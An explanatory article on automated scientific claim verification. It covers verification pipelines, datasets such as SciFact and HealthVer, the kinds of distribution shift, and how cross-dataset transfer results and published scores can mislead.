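# When scientific claims differ from those a verification system was tuned on

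## How scientific claims are verified and what can change between tuning and use

Scientific claim verification is the task of deciding whether research evidence supports a claim, such as "drug A lowers blood pressure in adults". Some developers build automated systems to help researchers keep up with a literature too large to read, while others build them to check health and climate claims that circulate on the web. Both kinds of system take a claim, search a collection of documents and return one of three verdicts: supported, refuted, or not enough information (NEI).

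Developers train and adjust a verification system on one collection of labelled claims, the source dataset. The claims that users bring later form the target dataset, which may not resemble the source. Claims from the same distribution as the source claims are in-domain, and those from another distribution are out-of-distribution. The change in distribution is called a distribution shift. After a shift, the system still returns verdicts in the same format, but Pan, Zhang and Kan (2023), in *Investigating Zero- and Few-shot Generalization in Fact Verification*, found that models trained on one dataset generally do poorly on others.

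### One claim through the pipeline

A verification pipeline has three parts: a retriever that finds evidence, a verifier (called the reader in some papers) that judges the claim against that evidence, and a decision rule that turns the verifier's scores into a verdict. An example claim is "Rapamycin slows aging in fruit flies", from SciFact, a dataset that *Fact or Fiction* (Wadden, Lin and colleagues, 2020) introduced along with a baseline pipeline called VeriSci.

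VeriSci's retriever compares the claim with 5,183 research abstracts by TF-IDF similarity, a measure that counts shared words and gives rare words more weight. It then passes the k closest abstracts to the next stage. Wadden and colleagues set k to three because that value gave the best results for the whole pipeline on the development set, 300 labelled claims kept out of training for such choices. Three may be a poor choice for a corpus of millions of abstracts.

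The verifier then uses two models. The first scores every sentence of each retrieved abstract between 0 and 1 for relevance to the claim, and the pipeline keeps the sentences above a threshold t, which is also chosen on the development set. The second reads the kept sentences alongside the claim and scores each of the three verdicts. For the rapamycin claim, the relevant abstract reports that "feeding rapamycin to adult Drosophila produces life span extension", so the correct verdict is "supported". VeriSci found this abstract but still failed on it, and Wadden and colleagues attribute the error to missing background knowledge that Drosophila is a fruit fly.

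Besides tuning the thresholds, the developers compared language models and training sets on the same development claims. The model that assigns verdicts did best when trained first on FEVER, a large general dataset, and then on SciFact (81.9% accuracy, against 75.7% with SciFact alone). The model that selects sentences did best when trained on SciFact alone. Because the pipeline's two models were trained on different data, a new kind of claim may cause errors in one but not the other.

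VeriSci assigns each abstract the verdict with the highest score, or NEI if no sentences from the abstract were kept. An operator who worries about false acceptances could instead require a score above 0.9 for a supported verdict, but would need labelled claims to choose that threshold.

VeriSci gives a verdict for each abstract but does not combine them into one for the claim. Wadden and colleagues chose this because an overall truth label for a scientific claim would need a systematic review by a team of experts. Most users want one answer per claim, so a working pipeline usually needs a rule for combining verdicts. *CLIMATE-FEVER* (Diggelmann, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2020) uses such a rule to turn human judgements of five evidence sentences into a label for the claim. Each sentence gets its label by majority vote, and a tie counts as not enough information (NEI). The claim is supported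 if at least one sentence supports it and none refutes it, refuted if at least one refutes it and none supports it, disputed if some support it and others refute it, and NEI otherwise.

When a pipeline applies this rule to a model's verdicts, its results depend on how much evidence it retrieves. Suppose the verifier wrongly finds support or refutation in 5% of irrelevant sentences, and that these errors are independent. With five irrelevant sentences, the chance of at least one such error is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. With twenty, it is about 64%. Developers therefore have to choose the retrieval depth, the verifier's threshold and the combination rule together, usually by testing combinations on source claims.

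### Four datasets and four meanings of NEI

SciFact's 1,409 claims come from citation sentences, in which one paper describes another's findings. Four experts in scientific language processing and nineteen life-science students rewrote these sentences as claims about a single finding, without seeing the cited paper's abstract. Because citations nearly always agree with what they cite, an expert then negated some of the claims to obtain refuted ones. A claim is labeled NEI when the cited abstract does not settle it. The abstract then has no annotated evidence sentences, and experimenters differ in what they give the verifier instead. Wadden and colleagues used the sentences in the abstract most similar to the claim, while Kumar (2026), in *Small LLMs for Biomedical Claim Verification*, left the evidence field empty.

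HealthVer is a collection of public claims about COVID-19, introduced in *Evidence-based Fact-Checking of Health-related Claims* (2021). Sarrouti, Ben Abacha and colleagues entered 80 common questions into a web search engine, extracted claims from the results (mostly news articles, blogs and social media), and paired them with statements from research abstracts. In HealthVer, a pair labelled NEI (not enough information) still includes evidence, but that evidence is neutral towards the claim or irrelevant to it.

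Climate-FEVER holds 1,535 claims that Diggelmann and colleagues gathered from the internet, drawing equally on scientifically informed sites and on sites sceptical of climate change. Climate scientists then selected the checkable ones. An automatic retriever chose five Wikipedia sentences as evidence for each claim. The label NEI (not enough information) means that none of the five clearly supports or refutes the claim. This label depends partly on the retriever, since a better one might have found a sentence that settled the claim.

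Much of this work builds on *FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018), a large general dataset. Annotators wrote claims from Wikipedia sentences and then altered them, for example by negating them or swapping one entity for another. The label NEI (not enough information) means that nothing in Wikipedia could support or refute the claim.

| Dataset | Size | Evidence | Supported | Refuted | NEI |
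|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciFact | 1,409 claims | Research abstracts | 39% | 24% | 37% |
| HealthVer | 14,330 claim–evidence pairs | Statements from research abstracts | 35% | 23% | 43% |
| Climate-FEVER | 1,535 claims | Five Wikipedia sentences | 43% | 16% | 31% (10% disputed) |
| FEVER (training part) | 145,449 claims | Wikipedia introductions | 55% | 20% | 25% |

What a pipeline learns about NEI depends on the dataset, because the same label can refer to one abstract, one passage, five retrieved sentences or a whole encyclopedia. Researchers also disagree about how to describe SciFact's claims. Wadden and colleagues call them natural because they derive from real citations, Sarrouti and colleagues call them synthetic because annotators wrote them, and Pan and colleagues group them with natural claims. It seems safer to ask how people produced a set of claims than to rely on either word.

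### Three kinds of shift

Here, x is a claim together with its evidence, and y is the verdict. P(x) is the mix of claim–evidence pairs that reach the verifier, and P(y) is the share of each verdict. P(y|x) is the probability of each verdict for a given pair, and P(x|y) is the mix of pairs within a given verdict. Researchers long used overlapping names for changes in these quantities, until Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012) proposed common definitions in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*. Three kinds of change matter here.

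In covariate shift, P(x) changes but P(y|x) does not. For example, HealthVer collected its questions early in the pandemic and notes that misinformation later moved from the origins and treatment of COVID-19 to the effects of vaccines. A verifier tuned on HealthVer would meet unfamiliar vocabulary and study designs in the later claims, but a careful reader would judge any particular claim and passage the same way in either period.

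In label shift, which Moreno-Torres and colleagues call prior probability shift, P(y) changes while P(x|y) stays the same. Test set designers often create this shift. In SciFact's training set, 41% of claims are supported and 21% are refuted, whereas its test set has 100 claims for each verdict. If the designers sampled at random within each verdict, the claims for a given verdict have the same distribution in both sets, and only the proportions of verdicts differ.

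In concept shift, P(y|x) changes, so the same claim with the same evidence gets a different verdict. This can happen when annotators follow a different rule. Suppose a claim says that vitamins C and D may help the immune system fight COVID-19, and a passage supports this for vitamin D but does not mention vitamin C. Under HealthVer's rule, the claim counts as supported, because evidence can support one part and be neutral on the rest. An annotator who required evidence for the whole claim would choose "not enough information" (NEI). FEVER has a stricter rule for refutation. Thorne and colleagues told annotators that a sentence calling Shakira a Colombian singer does not refute "Shakira is Canadian", since a person may hold two citizenships. Climate-FEVER is looser about numbers, and its annotators accepted a somewhat different figure for sea-level rise as support for a claim of six metres.

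Concept shift can occur even when the annotation guidelines stay the same. If reasonable annotators could disagree about a claim and its evidence, a different annotation team may be enough to cause it. Sarrouti and colleagues describe a claim that COVID-19 cases drop a little in warm weather, paired with a study reporting 13 to 17 fewer cases a day per degree, and concede that reasonable annotators could choose any of the three verdicts.

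When a large trial overturns an accepted treatment, the verdict on claims about that treatment changes. For a verifier that reads the trial, this is a change in P(x), because x includes the evidence and the rule connecting evidence to verdict has not changed. For a model that judges claims from memory, without being given evidence, it is a change in P(y|x), or concept shift.

### Why real shifts mix them

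Moreno-Torres and colleagues based the definitions on the direction of causation. Covariate shift applies to problems where the input determines the label, and label shift to problems where the label produces the input, as a disease produces symptoms. Claim verification fits both descriptions. An annotator reads the text and decides the verdict from it, but the expert who wrote SciFact's negations first set out to produce a refuted claim and then wrote the text to fit.

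The definitions also overlap mathematically. If the text of a pair fully determines its verdict, changing only the proportions of the verdicts leaves both P(x|y) and P(y|x) intact, so the change meets the definitions of both label shift and covariate shift. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) discusses this overlap and removes it by defining covariate shift to require a change in P(x|y). Definitions of concept shift vary too. For problems where the input determines the label, Moreno-Torres and colleagues use the term only when P(x) stays fixed. A later survey, *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), uses it for any change in the relation between input and label.

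In practice, a new source of claims changes several things at once. Moving from SciFact to HealthVer replaces claims condensed from the literature with claims from the web, narrows the subject to COVID-19, raises the share of NEI from 37% to 43%, and adds the rule about partial support. In 2012, Moreno-Torres and colleagues thought such combined shifts were rarer than the pure kinds and so hard that they considered them impossible to solve. Later work treats combined shifts as normal. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) notes criticism that the pure assumptions are insufficient for common adaptation tasks, and analyses a mixed form that arises when label shift and covariate shift occur one after the other. A fact-checking service would see something similar if rumours first raised the share of false claims and then moved to a new subject. *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance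 When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (2022) studies another mixture, in which the labels and a few of the features change jointly.

There is some evidence from outside science on how often covariate and concept shift occur together. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) examined eight prediction tasks on business records and classed four as having both, though the count is rough because the classification rests on summary statistics. Accuracy rose on six of the eight tasks after the shift, by 63 points on one of them. This can happen when the new data contain more of the common, easy classes, so a stable or improving score is weak evidence that the claims have stayed the same.

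An operator also cannot tell the kinds of shift apart by watching unlabelled claims arrive. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) points out that, under its assumptions, data alone cannot distinguish label shift from covariate shift. Suppose a verifier starts accepting twice as many claims as it used to. More of the claims may be true, or the claims may now be about a subject where the verifier accepts too readily. To find out which, the operator needs labels for some of the new claims, or outside knowledge of where they come from.

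### How claims differ in practice

The claims a verifier checks in use can differ from those it was tuned on in both field and authorship. SciFact draws on journals ranging from basic biology to clinical medicine, and its claims are almost entirely biomedical, so it includes hazard ratios and gene knockouts but very little about ice sheets. An expert who condenses a citation writes a compact statement of one finding, while members of the public write "could be effective", combine several facts in a sentence, or leave out the population and the dose. AI systems now write claims too.

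How specific a claim is varies partly with who wrote it. The average FEVER claim has 9.4 tokens (words or pieces of words), while HealthVer's average 19 words. A longer claim often combines several claims, and evidence may support one part and refute another. Other claims are too vague for any single study to settle. Annotation rules determine whether these vague claims are labeled NEI, labeled supported or excluded, so a change in specificity can also bring concept shift.

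Both the claims and the documents available to check them change over time. HealthVer's evidence comes from a version of a COVID-19 research collection dated 16 July 2020, before results from any large vaccine trial were available.

Evidence can change form while the claims stay the same. Pan and colleagues compared eleven versions of fact-checking datasets, with average evidence lengths from about 30 to about 369 tokens. The version of HealthVer on Hugging Face, a site for sharing datasets and models, pairs the original claims with full abstracts instead of single statements. A verifier tuned on the statements would have to find the relevant sentence in the abstract.

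The share of claims that are true also varies, depending heavily on who selects them. Climate Feedback, a website where scientists review claims in the media, exists mostly to correct errors, and *Automatic Claim Review for Climate Science via Explanation Generation* (2021) reports that the vast majority of the site's claims are labeled incorrect or partially incorrect. Claims taken from citation sentences are nearly all supported before anyone negates them. Across the datasets that Pan and colleagues compared, the share of pairs labeled NEI ranges from 4% to 64%.

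### What a changed share of true claims does to the scores

Here, a "true" claim is one whose correct verdict is "supported". If a verifier accepts 90% of true claims and 10% of false ones, its recall, the share of true claims it accepts, is 90%. Its precision, the share of accepted claims that are true, depends on the mix of true and false claims it receives.

A verifier's precision, the share of its acceptances that are right, depends on how many of the claims it receives are true. If a verifier accepts 90% of true claims and 10% of false ones, and 500 of 1,000 claims are true, it accepts 450 true claims and 50 false ones, so its precision is 90%. If only 100 of the 1,000 are true, it accepts 90 true claims and 90 false ones, and its precision is 50%. With p as the share of true claims, precision is 0.9p / (0.9p + 0.1(1 − p)), which falls to about 16% at p = 0.02.

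The verifier accepts the same share of true claims and the same share of false claims as it did before. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) prove in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* that under label shift, any fixed model's error rates within each true label stay the same, because its output depends on the label only through x, and P(x|y) has not changed. If P(x|y) does change, this guarantee no longer holds. False claims from a new field might be harder to reject, and the verifier could wrongly accept 30% of them instead of 10%.

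Overall accuracy does not reveal the problem, because the verifier judges 900 of the 1,000 claims correctly in both cases, which is 90%. But the probability that a claim with a given score is true has changed. By Bayes' rule, the odds that such a claim is true equal a fixed factor for that score multiplied by the odds that any claim is true. Suppose that when half of all claims are true, 80% of claims with a certain score are true, or odds of 4 to 1. When only a tenth of all claims are true, the odds at that score fall to 4 to 9, or a probability of 31%. An acceptance threshold that developers chose on the balanced set now lets through claims that are more likely false than true.

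F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and is low if either one is low. Macro-F1 computes F1 for each verdict separately and averages the results with equal weight, so a rare verdict counts as much as a common one. Macro-F1 still depends on the mix of verdicts, despite the equal weighting, because the precision inside each F1 depends on it. In the example, with acceptance and rejection as the two verdicts, macro-F1 is 0.90 when half the claims are true. When a tenth are true, F1 is 0.64 for acceptance and 0.94 for rejection, and macro-F1 drops to 0.79. The average of the two recalls remains at 0.90, so recall for each verdict is useful to report alongside macro-F1.

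Published scores need the same care. Kumar reports macro-F1 over the three verdicts, as do Sarrouti and colleagues. Wadden and colleagues report micro-F1, which pools all decisions before computing precision and recall. They count only abstracts that support or refute a claim, so an NEI claim affects the score only when the system wrongly produces evidence for it. Thorne and colleagues report accuracy, but for supported and refuted claims they give credit only if the system also returns correct evidence. The SciFact and FEVER test sets also have equal numbers of supported, refuted and NEI claims, so precision measured on them applies to claims in that same even mix, which few users will have.

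## Testing a verifier on claims from another dataset

A test set drawn from the source dataset measures how well a verifier handles more claims of the same kind. To find out how it handles other kinds, developers usually train it on the source and score it on a target dataset that different people built. This cross-dataset test takes little work because the labels already exist, but a low score is easy to misread because it has several possible causes. The verifier may have learned something that holds only in the source, the target may be hard for every verifier, the two datasets may define NEI differently, or the training run may have failed.

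### Setting up the test

Developers first need a target dataset that differs from the source in ways they can list. *MultiVerS* (Wadden, Lo and colleagues, 2021) lists such differences among three datasets, covering their field, the source of their claims, whether a claim makes one assertion or several, and how the refuted claims arose. SciFact and HealthVer differ in all four, so a drop in performance from one to the other could come from any of them. COVIDFact takes claims about COVID-19 from Reddit and has no NEI label. Its builders created refuted claims with a program that replaced important words, which made the labels somewhat noisy.

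Sometimes developers can test a verifier by changing little besides the evidence. Pan and colleagues prepared two versions of FEVER, one with individual evidence sentences and one with whole Wikipedia paragraphs, and trained RoBERTa-large, a 2019 language model with 355 million parameters, on each. On the paragraph version, the model trained on sentences scored a macro-F1 of 55.57 (out of 100), while the model trained on paragraphs scored 85.58. The same people wrote the claims in both versions, on the same topics, so the 30-point difference must come almost entirely from the evidence.

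The next step is to align the labels. Dropping NEI claims makes nearly any two datasets compatible, and *DecomposeRL (2026)*, which trains a model to verify claims by asking questions about them, does this for all eleven of its test benchmarks. Dropping these claims also makes the test much easier. When Pan and colleagues removed them from both training and testing, the score of a FEVER-trained model on SciFact rose from 56.15 to 87.37. Dropping a smaller class can also make the test easier, though by less. Their paragraph version of Climate-FEVER has 1,381 claims instead of 1,535. The difference is about the size of the "disputed" class, which suggests that they dropped that class, and it probably holds some of the hardest claims.

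Merging datasets carelessly can also tie a verdict to one dataset. Lakshmi Narayanan, Narenkarthik and Naren Kumar (2026), in *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs*, merged SciFact with CliniFact, a dataset of clinical research claims, into a benchmark of 2,035 claims. They left out SciFact's NEI claims, and CliniFact has no refuted claims. All 1,025 NEI claims in the benchmark therefore come from CliniFact and all 152 refuted ones from SciFact. A program that labelled every SciFact claim refuted and every CliniFact claim NEI would score a macro-F1 of 43 without reading any evidence. The study's baseline, a model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, scored 32.

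The baseline's low score has a related cause. Lakshmi Narayanan and colleagues chose its threshold using SciFact claims that were all either supported or refuted. Their decision rule rescales the support and refutation scores to add up to 1, and returns NEI only if both are below 0.52. This means both scores must be between 0.48 and 0.52, yet NEI is the correct verdict for half of the benchmark.

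Training sets from different datasets should be the same size when their results are compared. In Kumar's tests, BioLinkBERT, a small language model pretrained on biomedical text, scored 31.5 on HealthVer after training on 1,008 SciFact examples. Trained on HealthVer instead, it scored 62.4 with 1,008 examples and 81.9 with 10,590. About 20 of the 50 points between the lowest and highest scores come from having ten times as many examples, not from the change of dataset.

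Once the data is ready, developers should test in both directions and report F1 for each verdict, since an average can hide that a verifier has stopped returning one verdict. It also helps to know the score of a verifier that always returns the same verdict. If a share q of the test claims has that verdict, the verifier's precision on it is q and its recall is 1, so its F1 there is 2q / (1 + q). Its F1 on the other two verdicts is zero, so its macro-F1 is 2q / (3(1 + q)). On a test set where 43% of the claims are supported, always answering "supported" gives a macro-F1 of about 20 out of 100.

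The final comparison is with a verifier of the same kind trained on the target. Suppose a verifier scores 85 on its source and 60 on its target. If a verifier trained on the target also scores 60 there, the target is simply hard and the change of training data cost nothing. If it scores 80, the change cost 20 points. Writing F(A→B) for the score of a verifier trained on dataset A and tested on dataset B, with S for the source and T for the target:

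raw drop = F(S→S) − F(S→T)

transfer gap = F(T→T) − F(S→T)

The raw drop is 25 points in both versions of the example, while the transfer gap is 0 in one and 20 in the other. The raw drop minus the transfer gap is F(S→S) − F(T→T), the difference between the two in-domain scores, which does not depend on transfer. In a two-way test, the two raw drops have the same sum as the two transfer gaps. But if one dataset gives unusually high in-domain scores, the raw drop will look large in the direction that starts from that dataset and small in the other, even when the transfer gaps are equal.

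The transfer gap has its own weakness because it depends on how good the target-trained verifier is. An operator without labels for the target cannot compute the gap and has only the raw drop, or an estimate of that drop.

### Holding out a dataset, a field or a paper

Holding out a whole dataset is the most demanding test, because the topic, claim writers, evidence and annotation rules may all be new. With so many possible changes, it is hard to tell from the score which one caused the errors. A held-out dataset may also still share sources with the training data. *DecomposeRL* counts nine of its eleven benchmarks as in-domain because they share at least one source corpus with the training data, and two as out-of-domain because they contribute nothing to training. One of those two, LLM-AggreFact, combines nine older datasets. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), who analysed the same collection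 in *What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?*, list WiCE among the nine, but *DecomposeRL* counts WiCE as in-domain.

The term "zero-shot" also needs careful reading. In *MultiVerS*, it describes a model that has not trained on fact-checking data from the target dataset, though it may have trained on FEVER and on claims made from the titles of biomedical papers. Kumar uses it for models that receive only a prompt.

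Holding out a field changes the subject matter but keeps the annotation rules and the claim source fixed. This is the right test for a developer whose users will bring the same sort of claim about a new subject, but it won't reveal problems caused by lay wording or a different meaning of NEI. Few datasets allow it, since most cover one field. *SciClaimEval* (Ho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) would allow such a test because it collects claims from machine learning, language processing and medicine under one set of rules, although it breaks down its scores by type of evidence and not by field.

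Some evidence suggests that a verifier makes different kinds of errors in different fields. Rao and Callison-Burch trained a one-billion-parameter verifier on reasoning steps written for LLM-AggreFact claims, then classified its errors on three sets of claims. On SciFact, the most common error (41.4% of errors) was overcaution, where the verifier rejected a claim because the document did not spell out every part of it. For example, it rejected a claim about the 1,000 Genomes Project because the document did not mention the number of genomes. On mathematical claims, 43.2% of errors were failed calculations. On general claims, the most common error was accepting a claim because its wording resembled the document's. Rao and Callison-Burch recommend reporting a score for each field, which seems right. However, their three sets also differ in who wrote the claims and how, and a larger model might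 make different errors.

Holding out source papers is a more modest test. In SciFact, Wadden and colleagues had annotators write up to three claims from a single citation sentence, and an expert later negated some of them. A random split can therefore put a claim in the training set and its negation in the test set, both paired with the same abstract. Keeping all claims from one source paper on the same side of the split prevents this. The resulting in-domain score is more reliable, but it doesn't measure how well the verifier handles new fields, new claim writers or new rules.

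Datasets are often split without regard to which claim or paper each example came from. Kumar's training and validation sets together hold 1,261 examples, but SciFact has only 809 training claims, so some claims produced several examples. A random split probably put some of those claims in both sets. The test examples came from SciFact's separate development set, so any overlap affects the choice of training settings more than the final scores. In SciClaimEval, the validation set draws on 139 of the 180 papers and the test set on 164, so at least 123 papers appear in both. A team that adjusts its prompts on the validation set has already seen most of the papers behind the test claims.

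### The 2023 transfer tables

Pan and colleagues ran the broadest of these experiments, though on a model that is now several generations old. They trained RoBERTa-large on each of eleven dataset versions, made from eight original datasets, and tested it on the others. For the eight versions that use all three verdicts, they report that the best score after training on another version was on average 20.80% below the in-domain score. That percentage appears to be relative, because the scores in their table give an average loss of about 16 points.

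The average combines very different results. The largest loss, 50 points, is on PubHealth, a set of public health claims paired with journalists' written judgements. Only 4% of its claims are NEI, and a FEVER-trained model scored 21.61 on it with three verdicts but 58.25 with two. The paragraph version of Climate-FEVER shows a gain of 10 points, but its best training source was the sentence version of the same dataset.

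In-domain training also did worse in a less trivial case. A model trained on the sentence version of FEVER scored 56.15 on the sentence version of SciFact, while a model trained on SciFact's own 868 training examples scored 54.27, a transfer gap of −1.9. The small gap is very weak evidence that general Wikipedia claims prepare a verifier for science as well as scientific claims do, because the SciFact model was a poor reference. Its F1 on refuted claims was only 18.5, and it had far fewer training examples than the FEVER model, which had 145,327. When Pan and colleagues gave the FEVER model a further 150 examples from SciFact, its score rose to 76.39, so a much better reference was possible.

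To separate the effects of training-set size and content, Pan and colleagues repeated the test with 800 training examples from each of five datasets. The FEVER model's score on SciFact fell from 56.15 to 19.64. They concluded that size contributes a lot to transfer, and that at equal size natural claims transfer slightly better than artificial ones. The constant-answer formula casts doubt on the second conclusion. The last column of the table below gives the approximate score for always returning one verdict, calculated from the verdict shares that Pan and colleagues report.

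| 800 training examples from | Tested on | Macro-F1 | Score of a constant answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | VitaminC | 22.20 | 22.2 (always supported) |
| VitaminC | SciFact | 20.04 | 20.0 (always supported) |
| Climate-FEVER | SciFact | 17.24 | 17.3 (always NEI) |
| Climate-FEVER | PubHealth | 2.51 | 2.6 (always NEI) |
| SciFact | Climate-FEVER | 30.50 | 26.0 (always NEI) |

VitaminC is another dataset of artificial claims about Wikipedia. The first four rows match so closely that these models had almost certainly learned to give the same answer to every claim. Two of their sources have artificial claims and one has natural claims, so the type of claim does not explain the failure. More likely, 800 examples were too few to train this model reliably. The control supports the conclusion about size, but it can hardly be used to rank the datasets by claim quality.

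The same problem probably affects some of the results with full training sets. In the two-verdict test, a model trained on SciFact scored 33.64 on FEVER and 33.51 on FAVIQ, a balanced set of claims made from users' questions. A model that always gives the same answer scores 33.3 on a balanced two-verdict set. Pan and colleagues found that models trained on natural claims did badly on artificial ones, with an average relative loss of 72%, but part of that loss may come from models that never learned the task from their small training sets.

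After transfer, refuted claims are the hardest in all eight of the three-verdict versions. On the sentence version of SciFact, F1 averaged over the other source datasets was 47.4 for supported claims, 55.7 for NEI and 22.2 for refuted claims. With in-domain training, refuted claims had the lowest F1 only in the two Climate-FEVER and two SciFact versions, while NEI had the lowest in the other four. Transfer alone therefore does not explain why refuted climate and science claims are difficult.

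### SciFact to HealthVer and back

Kumar's June 2026 study follows most of the procedure above. Kumar trained four models on 1,008 examples from SciFact and, separately, on 1,008 from HealthVer, then tested each trained version on both datasets. The models were BioLinkBERT and three general language models with between 3 and 7 billion parameters (Phi-3-mini, Qwen2.5-3B and Mistral-7B). Kumar trained the general models with QLoRA, which compresses a model's weights and trains a small set of added ones, so that training can run on a single graphics processor.

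The table gives macro-F1, with SF for SciFact and HV for HealthVer. The last two columns are transfer gaps calculated from Kumar's scores.

| Model | SF→SF | SF→HV | HV→HV | HV→SF | Gap on HV | Gap on SF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioLinkBERT | 87.5 | 31.5 | 62.4 | 53.3 | 30.9 | 34.2 |
| Phi-3-mini | 86.4 | 36.0 | 65.1 | 59.2 | 29.1 | 27.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 86.8 | 43.2 | 53.6 | 37.9 | 10.4 | 48.9 |
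| Mistral-7B | 88.4 | 44.4 | 65.2 | 69.3 | 20.8 | 19.1 |

All four models scored 100 on NEI when trained and tested on SciFact. Kumar traced this to the evidence field, which was empty in all 243 NEI training examples but contained text in every supported or refuted example. The validation and test sets had the same pattern, so a model could identify NEI by checking whether the field was empty.

In HealthVer, NEI claims come with a passage, so the cue is missing. BioLinkBERT trained on SciFact correctly labeled only one of HealthVer's 727 NEI test pairs. It labeled 647 as supported and 79 as refuted. These counts are the most direct evidence in the study that the model had learned a shortcut.

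The empty field comes from Kumar's decision to give the models only the annotated evidence sentences, which the study calls standard practice. Kumar instead describes it as a flaw in SciFact, saying that the dataset assigns NEI when no cited evidence exists. According to Wadden and colleagues, however, every SciFact claim has at least one cited abstract, and the 516 NEI claims lack only annotated evidence sentences. Wadden and colleagues used the abstracts of NEI claims when they trained their own sentence selector, and the *MultiVerS* model reads whole abstracts. Developers who supply abstracts avoid this particular shortcut. Those who supply only the marked evidence from another dataset could create it again if only the supported and refuted claims have such evidence.

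Kumar also argues that the shortcut explains the collapse in performance, and that domain shift is ruled out, because the collapse occurs in only one direction. Mistral-7B trained on SciFact falls from 88.4 to 44.4 when it moves to HealthVer, but trained on HealthVer, it rises from 65.2 to 69.3 when it moves to SciFact. Kumar reasons that an ordinary difference between the datasets would hurt performance similarly in both directions.

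The transfer gaps weaken this argument considerably. On HealthVer, the SciFact-trained Mistral-7B is 65.2 − 44.4 = 20.8 points behind the HealthVer-trained one. On SciFact, the HealthVer-trained model is 88.4 − 69.3 = 19.1 points behind the SciFact-trained one. The two gaps differ by 1.7 points, which is within sampling error for a SciFact test set of 450 examples. The models' raw drops from their own dataset to the other differ by 48.1 points, but 46.4 of those are twice the difference between the in-domain scores, 88.4 and 65.2. The apparent one-way drop therefore comes almost entirely from the higher in-domain score on SciFact.

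The other models do not support the argument either. BioLinkBERT and Phi-3-mini also have similar gaps in both directions. Qwen2.5-3B has a much larger gap on SciFact, and its raw score falls by 15.7 points in the direction that is supposed to be safe.

The scores for each verdict fit Kumar's explanation better. For Mistral-7B, the NEI gap is 42.6 points on HealthVer and 25.7 on SciFact, so it is larger where a shortcut would do the most harm. The gaps for supported claims are 11.0 on HealthVer and 8.7 on SciFact. For refuted claims they are 8.8 and 22.9, so the HealthVer-trained model also has a serious weakness on refuted claims that the empty fields do not obviously explain.

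The shortcut also distorts the comparison on SciFact, because the reference model's NEI score of 100 is artificial. If that score were 82.3, the prompted GPT-4o's score on the same claims, the reference macro-F1 would be 82.5 and the transfer gap would be 13.2 instead of 19.1. This would restore some of the asymmetry. But the HealthVer-trained model's NEI score of 74.3 also comes from claims with blank evidence, which was absent from its training data, and its performance on real but inconclusive abstracts is unknown. Settling this would require repeating the experiment with sentences from the cited abstracts in the empty fields.

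Kumar's comparison between datasets is also uneven because the training settings were tuned only on SciFact. Kumar tried nine combinations on SciFact's validation set, where scores ranged from 74.5 to 88.4, and used the best one for HealthVer as well. The HealthVer-trained models may therefore perform worse than they could, on both HealthVer and SciFact.

The paper's main claim, that Mistral-7B beats GPT-4o and GPT-5 at a fraction of the cost, also needs some caution. On SciFact, Mistral-7B's lead over GPT-4o (88.4 against 85.6) comes entirely from NEI, where the fields are empty. GPT-4o is level on supported claims (86.8 against 86.5) and well ahead on refuted ones (87.7 against 78.6), and Kumar found no reliable difference between the two models overall in a significance test. On HealthVer, Mistral-7B leads GPT-4o by 12 points, but GPT-4o's prompt did not include HealthVer's rule that support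 for part of a claim counts as support. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so its scores of 77.9 on SciFact and 42.4 on HealthVer don't reliably indicate how well it would do with more.

The paper's list of contributions also compares two different measures, Mistral-7B's NEI score of 74.3 on SciFact and a macro-F1 of 60.8 for BioLinkBERT trained on ten times as much HealthVer data. Mistral-7B's macro-F1 is 69.3, so it still leads, but by 8.5 points instead of 13.5. On NEI alone, BioLinkBERT is slightly ahead, with 75.3.

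### From text to tables and figures

All of these tests use text as evidence, but many scientific claims rest on a table or graph. The first release of SciClaimEval, which tests claims of this kind, has 1,664 examples, each pairing a sentence from a published paper with a table or figure that the paper cites for it. To create refuted examples, annotators kept the claim and edited the evidence, for instance by changing a number in a table or swapping two labels in a graph's legend. Most claims therefore appear with both the original and the edited evidence, so the wording of the claim gives no clue to the verdict. The dataset has no NEI label.

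Ho and colleagues gave eleven models the evidence as images. The best was o4-mini, a 2025 model from OpenAI, with a macro-F1 of 81.7 on tables and 75.4 on figures in the test set. Human annotators scored 87.9 on tables and 89.6 on figures, though on only 45 and 35 examples. People did no worse on figures than on tables, which suggests that the models scored lower on figures more because they have trouble reading graphs than because the claims are harder. The comparison still doesn't isolate the effect of the form of evidence, because the claims about figures differ from those about tables.

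A later competition came closer to changing only the form of the evidence. *Overview of the NTCIR-19 SciClaimEval Task* (Ho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes 14 teams' results on a slightly corrected version of the dataset, where teams could use images or structured text such as JSON. Systems were scored on pair accuracy, which counts a claim as correct only if the system judges it correctly against both versions of the evidence. The TakasuLab team's system scored 73.8 with images and 71.3 with JSON. Structured text gave no clear advantage across the teams, but few of them tried it, and an earlier check of 100 automatically converted JSON tables found major errors in 19.

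The competition's design was also flawed because each claim came with two versions of its evidence. The six top-ranked systems all used this, typically by comparing the versions and giving them opposite verdicts. The best two teams reached a pair accuracy of 98.1, while the best score from a system that judged each example separately was TakasuLab's 73.8. The lower figure is the relevant one for a reviewer checking a real paper, who has one table and no altered copy to compare it with.

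TakasuLab's pair accuracy of 73.8% is about what we would expect from its accuracy on individual examples. The system was right on 86.5% of them, so if its errors on the two versions of a claim were independent, it would get both right 0.865² = 75% of the time. In their first paper, Ho and colleagues took the gap between macro-F1 and pair accuracy as a sign that models rely on superficial features, but independent errors alone would produce a gap about as large as TakasuLab's.

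The competition provides the only recent frontier scores relevant to this subject. One team, SciTrue, reported a pair accuracy of 74.4 for Claude Fable 5 and 70.2 for GPT-5.6 Sol on the development set, without using the pairs. These scores measure how well the models read tables and figures, and there is no source dataset to compare them with. No published study appears to have tested transfer between claim datasets with the frontier models of 2026. Such a test would make sense even without fine-tuning, because developers still choose a model's prompt, worked examples and acceptance threshold using some set of claims. They could choose these on SciFact, apply them unchanged to HealthVer, and compare the result with what the same model achieves when they are chosen on HealthVer.

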